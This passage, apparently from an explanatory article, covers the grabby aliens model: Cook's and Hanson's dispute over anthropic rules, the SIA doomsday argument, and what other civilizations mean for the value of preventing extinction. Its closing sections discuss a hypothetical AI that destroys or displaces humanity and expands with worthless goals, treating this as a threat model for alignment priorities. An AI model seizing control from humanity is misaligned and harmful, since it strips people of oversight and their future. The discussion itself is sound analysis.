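Cook thus reached the opposite conclusion using the paper's own rule and reference class. SSA favours universes in which a large share of civilizations resemble ours. A deadline raises that share by removing late arrivals, but short planet lifetimes raise it more, because they also remove the long-lived planets where most civilizations would otherwise arise.

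Cook illustrated this with a simplified example in which evolution needs seven hard steps that each take 1,000 Gyr on average. If planets can last 1,000 Gyr, about 5,200 grabby civilizations exist by 20 Gyr after the Big Bang, enough to set a deadline. If planets last at most 10 Gyr, the expected number is 0.4 and there is no deadline. But the shorter limit fits our evidence about 10,000 times better. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who began 99% sure of the longer limit would end up 99% sure of the shorter one.

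There must also be enough grabby civilizations for the deadline to take effect, but not so many that we would not be here. Only a small part of the range Cook considered meets both conditions.

Someone who is certain that long-lived planets can support advanced life can rule out short lifetimes, and SSA then instead makes it likely that we will eventually meet grabby aliens. Less extreme confidence has a smaller effect. When Cook set the median for the maximum planet lifetime at 500 Gyr, the balanced probability that we are alone fell from 89% to about 58%.

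### The exchange with Hanson

Cook also argued that the original paper switches reference classes. Its estimate of n from Earth's remaining habitable time compares us with civilizations on planets that last about as long as Earth. Its claim that we are early compares us with all civilizations, including those on planets that last for trillions of years.

The narrow class supports a high n, but within it we are not especially early, because star formation is winding down and nearly all civilizations on planets like ours will appear within about 50 Gyr. In the wide class, finding ourselves on a short-lived planet is strong evidence that n is low or that long-lived planets are unsuitable. Our date looks very surprising only if n is high and planets last a long time, and Cook argued that neither class supports both conditions.

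Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in July 2022, in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. He thought Cook's calculation repeated the original paper's point that, without a deadline, we must accept either a low n or short planet lifetimes. He also objected to Cook's priors, which had medians of 0, 1 and 3 for n and about 10 Gyr for the maximum planet lifetime. Hanson put the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 Gyr. He argued that an analysis that gives so little weight to high values of n and maximum planet lifetime can't show whether they are compatible.

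Hanson distinguished two reasons why living on a short-lived planet favours a low maximum lifetime. First, a lower maximum leaves fewer other planets we could have found ourselves on, so each hundredfold reduction is favoured by a factor of ten. The second reason, the power law, is much stronger. Without a deadline, and even with only two hard steps, a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long is millions of times as likely to produce a civilization. Hanson argued that a deadline remains an alternative to short lifetimes because it cancels this second effect.

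Cook answered that the deadline only partly cancels it, because planets that formed before Earth have had longer to evolve life. If the universe became habitable 5 Gyr after the Big Bang and the deadline falls within the next billion years or so, the oldest suitable planets have about 10 Gyr, roughly twice as long as Earth has had. With seven hard steps, each of those planets is about 128 times as likely as a planet like ours to produce a civilization before the deadline.

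Cook stood by the charge about reference classes but conceded that we might have reasons independent of Earth's remaining time to expect more than three hard steps, such as how difficult the individual steps look. He called his own prior on n, the number of hard steps, "naive" for ignoring such reasons. Estimating n from biology avoids the problem of switching reference classes, though Mills and colleagues dispute the biology. Cook's main result would still hold, since a high n makes SSA favour short planet lifetimes even more strongly.

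### An argument that doesn't need earliness

SIA supports grabby aliens for a different reason. It favours universes with many civilizations like ours, and so universes in which such civilizations arise easily. If even a small share of them expand, grabby civilizations must be common in those universes too. There is a limit to how common they can be, because too many would have filled the universe before we arrived. SIA most favours universes close to this limit.

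Lukas Finnveden (2019) and Olson (2020) had already found that SIA points to expanding civilizations in our future, and Cook's results agree. This argument doesn't require long-lived planets or an early date for humanity. In the simulated universe that best fits our evidence under SIA, red dwarf planets are uninhabitable and evolution needs five hard steps. Even so, about 7,000 grabby civilizations eventually arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and they already control 22% of that volume.

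The near-certainty in Cook's table depends partly on the assumption that at least 1% of civilizations like ours become grabby. If the share could be far smaller, SIA would still imply that civilizations are plentiful, but almost all of them might stay quiet.

### Why aren't we grabby ourselves?

Grabby civilizations that fill millions of galaxies should contain nearly all the observers who ever live. *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta 2023) argues that if we are a random draw from all observers, as SSA assumes, we should expect to live in one of these civilizations. The model would then replace the surprise that we don't live around a red dwarf with the surprise that we don't live in a grabby civilization.

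Hanson and colleagues avoid this by counting only civilizations that have not yet become grabby. Barta objects that the choice looks arbitrary. If we can leave out grabby observers because we know we aren't grabby, we could also leave out observers around red dwarfs because we know we don't orbit one. Our date would then be ordinary, and we wouldn't need grabby aliens to explain it.

To see why we might count origins rather than people, suppose every civilization that later expands had recorded, at its start, a guess about the distance to its nearest neighbour. The guesses would be most accurate overall if each civilization treated its own starting point as typical. Each civilization counts once, however many people it later contains. This supports counting origins when predicting where civilizations start, but someone asking which observer they are can still reasonably count people.

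Barta also considers how grabby civilizations could contain few observers. Automated probes might do the expanding, or the aliens might lack consciousness. Each possibility requires an extra assumption, and even a sparse population could become enormous across millions of galaxies.

The choice of rule also has the largest effect on the results of *Where is everybody?* (Claude, 2026), an analysis that the business professor Ethan Mollick commissioned from Anthropic's AI model. Claude simulated two million universes and discarded those that conflicted with the timing of life on Earth or with the failure of searches to find anyone. Assuming that our existence tells us nothing about how common civilizations are, Claude estimated a 73% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and that nobody is on the way here from another galaxy.

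Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the chance that we are alone falls to 54%. There is a 45% chance that others arose in our galaxy but never spread, which leaves about 1% for civilizations that have spread here or are on their way. We would expect this from Barta's argument. Under SIA, the chance that we are alone is below 1%. Claude reran the analysis 400 times, varying its assumptions at random, and in 90% of the runs the chance that we are alone fell between 26% and 78%.

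## What the model implies for humanity's future and for AI

The second claim in the paper's title, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, follows from how the model counts civilizations. The date at which humanity appeared roughly fixes how many grabby civilizations arise. If each of them starts out quiet, the number of quiet civilizations is that number multiplied by R, the ratio of quiet civilizations to those that become grabby.

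### Why hope for ourselves conflicts with hope of finding others

If humanity is a typical quiet civilization, the chance that our descendants become grabby within about ten million years is 1/R. A larger R therefore makes humanity less likely to spread through the universe, though it makes us more likely to find neighbours.

Hanson and colleagues calculated how large R would have to be, assuming six hard steps and quiet civilizations that last a million years. The last column gives our chance of becoming grabby at that value of R.

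| To expect one quiet civilization | R must exceed about | Our chance |
|---|---|---|
| Active on our past light cone | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ever in our galaxy | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Active in our galaxy now | 10 million | 0.00001% |

The first row covers the whole visible universe and includes a civilization if light from its active period is reaching us today.

The second figure comes from a rough calculation. Suppose one grabby civilization arises for every ten million average galaxies, which is within the model's range. The Milky Way has as many stars as a thousand average galaxies, so there would be one grabby civilization for every 10,000 galaxies the size of ours. For our galaxy to have had even one quiet civilization, quiet ones must be about 10,000 times as common as grabby ones.

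In a co-author's Twitter poll on humanity's chances, the median answer corresponded to R = 2.5, which gives us a 40% chance of becoming grabby. At that value, the expected number of quiet civilizations that have ever existed in the Milky Way is 2.5/10,000, or 0.00025. Respondents this optimistic about humanity should therefore expect searches of our galaxy to find nobody.

These thresholds assume that grabby civilizations expand at the speed of light. At half that speed they would be closer together, and the threshold for one quiet civilization ever in our galaxy would be eight times lower. The poll's answer would then still imply only 0.002 such civilizations. If quiet civilizations last 10,000 years instead of a million, the two thresholds for active civilizations rise a hundredfold, which makes the search harder. Beacons that kept working long after their builders died would improve the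 odds of detecting a signal.

A high R need not mean that most civilizations die out early, since some may prefer not to expand. But Hanson and his coauthors think that in many of the futures where we never become grabby, extinction or some permanent limit will have made us unable to expand.

### The SIA doomsday argument

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a larger R is more probable because it means more civilizations like ours. Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that most of the Great Filter lies ahead of us. SIA favours an easy path to our stage, because more observers then reach it, so later obstacles must be the main reason the sky is empty.

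In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Mark Xu gives a simplified example in which a given star has a one in ten billion chance of producing an expanding civilization, and we have no idea how much of that improbability lies in steps we have already passed. SIA gives ten times more weight to hypotheses that make civilizations like ours ten times more common. About 90% of the weight therefore goes to cases where at least one star in ten produces a civilization like ours, and at most about one in a billion of those civilizations expands. The example exaggerates, because we would probably have noticed so many civilizations, but it shows how strongly SIA favors a filter that lies in our future.

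Olson and Ord worked out the same effect for expanding civilizations. Let q be the share of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand, so that q = 1/R. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations reach our stage in empty space. The number that find themselves where we are, with empty space around them, is then proportional to

γ × e^(−γqK)

The second factor is the share of the universe that is still empty, and K depends on the speed of expansion and the history of the universe. Nobody knows γ to within many orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord treat each order of magnitude as equally likely. Adding up over all values of γ gives a simple rule:

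new weight on q ∝ (old weight on q) / q

Halving q, the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand, lets twice as many civilizations reach our stage without changing how much space stays empty. Someone who considered a 50% and a 0.5% chance of expansion equally likely would therefore become 99% confident in the 0.5% figure. Their overall estimate of our chance of expanding would fall from about 25% to 1%.

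To expand, a civilization must both survive and choose to expand. If our uncertainties about the two are independent, the rule lowers our estimate of the chance of each, so we can't take comfort in assuming that q is low only because civilizations choose not to expand. The same applies to every hurdle that all civilizations face, but not to dangers peculiar to Earth. A survey that found no aliens would not change the estimate of q. If humanity began to expand, that success would exactly reverse the pessimism, but too late to help us plan.

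SIA also favours slow expansion, which lets Olson and Ord suggest a test that could come sooner. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to nearby stars, aims for 20% of lightspeed. If it succeeds easily and much higher speeds look feasible, something is wrong with SIA or with the model, and the pessimism about our survival loses its support. We would learn less from a failure, because ambitious projects fail for many reasons.

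### Objections to the doomsday argument

*SIA won't doom you*, by an early supporter of Grace's argument who changed his mind, objects that the argument ignores time. An empty sky is strong evidence of a filter only if others have had time to reach us. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the argument, since in the grabby aliens model many civilizations are still on their way. It doesn't defeat Olson and Ord's version, which tracks when civilizations arise and how far they have spread, and whose final rule doesn't depend on our date.

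Xu, whose post draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that SIA instead suggests we should expect to be in a simulation. A civilization that controlled many galaxies could run computer simulations of earlier ones. If each of its galaxies contained a trillion times as many simulated observers like us as a galaxy of doomed civilizations would contain real ones, SIA would favour, by a trillion to one, the hypothesis that civilizations expand and run simulations. If we are simulated, we have no particular reason to think that real civilizations at our stage fail. This removes the argument for a late filter, but our own future would still be insecure, since whoever runs a simulation can switch it off.

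Others reject SIA itself. Suppose two physical theories fit all the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. Under SIA, we should be almost certain that the theory with more observers is true before anyone runs an experiment to distinguish them. Many people find this absurd, and Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA either. Olson and Ord accept that there are reasons to doubt it, but note that every rule for reasoning about observers has problems.

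Even someone who accepts the doomsday argument may not need to act on it. Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) considers people who want to do the most good in total. If civilizations like ours rarely expand, many more of them are making the same choices as we are, but each has a much smaller effect on the future. These two differences roughly cancel, so such people should plan as though SIA gave no evidence about the filter ahead.

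### What we lose by never expanding

The case for preventing extinction often starts with how much space is at stake. Common Dreams (2021) describes the version by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who calls humanity's future "wild". Intelligent life may exist nowhere else in the Milky Way, or even in the surrounding supercluster of galaxies. If so, our choices could determine whether billions of stars are populated for billions of years.

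If other civilizations are coming, some of that space will be used without us. Let f be the share of our potential territory that others would eventually take, and let v be the value of their use of it compared with ours. If we never expand, the share of the value that is lost is

1 − f × v

The table works this out for two values of f. The first is Finnveden's estimate and the second describes a more crowded universe.

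| Value of others' use (v) | Loss if f = 0.64 | Loss if f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as ours) | 36% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 55% |
| 0 (worthless) | 100% | 100% |
| −1 (as bad as ours is good) | 164% | 190% |

If we are alone, as Cook's results under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) suggest, f is zero and the whole value is at stake.

Finnveden estimated f by simulating civilizations that spread at 80% of the speed of light. The estimate uses SIA, or a decision rule with the same practical results, and accounts for nobody having reached us. On average, other civilizations get to 95% of the space we could reach before we do. Without us, they would eventually take 64% of the remaining space, and the other 36% would stay empty. The 64% figure ranged from 49% to 81% under different assumptions about planets, evolution and travel. In reply to a comment, Finnveden defended a range of 30%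 to 95% and named whether travel between galaxies is possible as a main uncertainty.

The share f of the space we could take that would otherwise eventually go to someone else should be higher in the grabby aliens model than in Finnveden's estimate. Finnveden assumed that civilizations appear about 4.5 Gyr after their planets form, so they become rarer as planet formation declines. With several hard steps and long-lived planets, civilizations instead appear at a rising rate until space runs out, and f would be close to one.

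The formula ignores time, however. Others might reach our part of the universe a billion years after we could have filled it, and it would go unused in the meantime. Hanson stresses this period in *What Is At Stake?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He rejects the idea that all future value depends on us, but says that two large things do. The first is the lives of our descendants before they meet aliens, a meeting he expects in roughly a billion years, give or take a factor of ten. The second is our influence on the mix of cultures after that. Hanson thinks we should try to become worth imitating as well as to survive, because once many civilizations have met, our survival matters only through the difference we make to the others.

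### AI as humanity's successor

An AI that destroyed or displaced humanity could expand, and Cook points out that it would then be a grabby civilization itself. AI takeover is therefore a poor explanation for the empty sky, because if it often happened elsewhere, we should expect to see the AIs' territory. The SIA doomsday argument also gives no special reason to fear a takeover by an AI that expands, since that outcome counts as a success in q. An AI would act as a filter only if it ended its civilization and then did not expand.

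Such a takeover looks worse than extinction if other civilizations would eventually claim our territory. Suppose again that f is 0.9 and v is 0.5. If humanity dies out and nothing replaces it, others eventually produce 45% of the value we would have produced. If an AI with worthless goals takes the same territory and keeps everyone else out, the territory produces no value.

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares writes that he expects humanity's current approach to AI to turn out far worse than handing the future to a random alien species. He also thinks it plausible, though harder to predict, that a random alien species would do far worse than unmodified humans, who would do far worse than a friendly superintelligent AI. He concludes that aligning AI is very important, and that we shouldn't destroy ourselves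 in the hope that aliens will do better.

### Preventing extinction or shaping AI

Finnveden's estimates help in deciding how to divide effort between these problems. Preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics makes it more likely that we survive to claim space, but other civilizations would have used part of that space anyway. If they would use it as well as we would, this work has 36% of the long-term value it would have in an otherwise empty universe. If their use is worth half as much as ours, the figure is 68%. Work that improves how our civilization uses its space keeps its full value, because the improvement applies to all the space we hold. Finnveden puts AI alignment in this second group, since an unaligned AI would probably expand too.

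This reasoning can also change which AI safety work looks most valuable. The usual aim is to make it more likely that humanity both survives and builds AI with good values. If other civilizations would settle the space anyway, it matters more that whatever expands from Earth has good values. Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading then becomes a separate goal. Developers might, for example, give early systems an aversion to settling space and remove it once they had good reason to trust the systems.

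This shift makes sense only if other civilizations take most of the space and use it about as well as we would. The second condition is very uncertain, but there are reasons to accept it. We know little about how human ancestry would affect a civilization billions of years from now, so we have no clear grounds for thinking ours will be better than average. Species that reach the stars may also have gone through selection similar to ours. And if there are moral truths to discover, intelligent aliens could discover them too.

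On the other hand, our values may be products of our particular evolution and culture, in which case our descendants would be more likely than aliens to share them. Even a modest chance of this favours a human future, other things being equal. Aliens might also behave intelligently without being conscious, and many people would then say that their use of the universe had no value.

A more basic objection is that nobody should redirect large sums of money based on guesses about aliens. We don't know how life began, let alone how often it leads to civilizations that cross between galaxies, and assigning numbers to these unknowns doesn't make us less ignorant. But rejecting a precise estimate of f doesn't justify setting it to zero, which the argument from empty space requires. Uncertainty that deep would also weaken confident claims about the astronomical value of preventing extinction.

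Finnveden's central estimate cuts the long-term value of preventing extinction by a factor of about three at most, unless others would use the space better than we would. This is a modest correction, since estimates of how much a given project reduces extinction risk could easily be off by more than that. The correction becomes large only if f and v are both close to one, and even then it doesn't change the harm a catastrophe would do to people alive today.

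### Preparing AI to meet other civilizations

Cook's practical advice also concerns AI. Any meeting with another grabby civilization is probably hundreds of millions of years away. In the universe that best fits our evidence in Cook's model, light from one has about a one in twenty million chance of reaching us in the next century. By the time of a meeting, our descendants should be far more capable than we are, and most of what we do now will no longer matter.

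Cook thinks advanced AI may be an exception. If humanity hands control to an AI, deliberately or not, the system's values, commitments and way of making decisions could become permanent. Any alien civilization it met would presumably be run by AI as well. The design of the first such systems could therefore affect whether civilizations fight or cooperate when they meet.

We and other civilizations would have a lot to fight or bargain over. On Finnveden's figures, they would already hold most of the space we could reach, and would have wanted about two thirds of the rest. Finnveden suggests one useful bargain. If our neighbours were experimenting on minds without caring whether the minds suffered, we might offer them something in return for using some equivalent of anaesthesia.

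Cook also used simple models to show how such meetings would change the stakes. In the conflict model, civilizations fight over all the territory they could reach, and the losers lose everything. If such wars were likely enough, someone who wants the most total good would plan as if we had no neighbours, because our choices would achieve more in an empty universe. Trade has the opposite effect, since it lets a civilization influence resources it doesn't control. Both results depend on today's choices still mattering when the civilizations meet, and Cook acknowledges that their effects might fade long before then.
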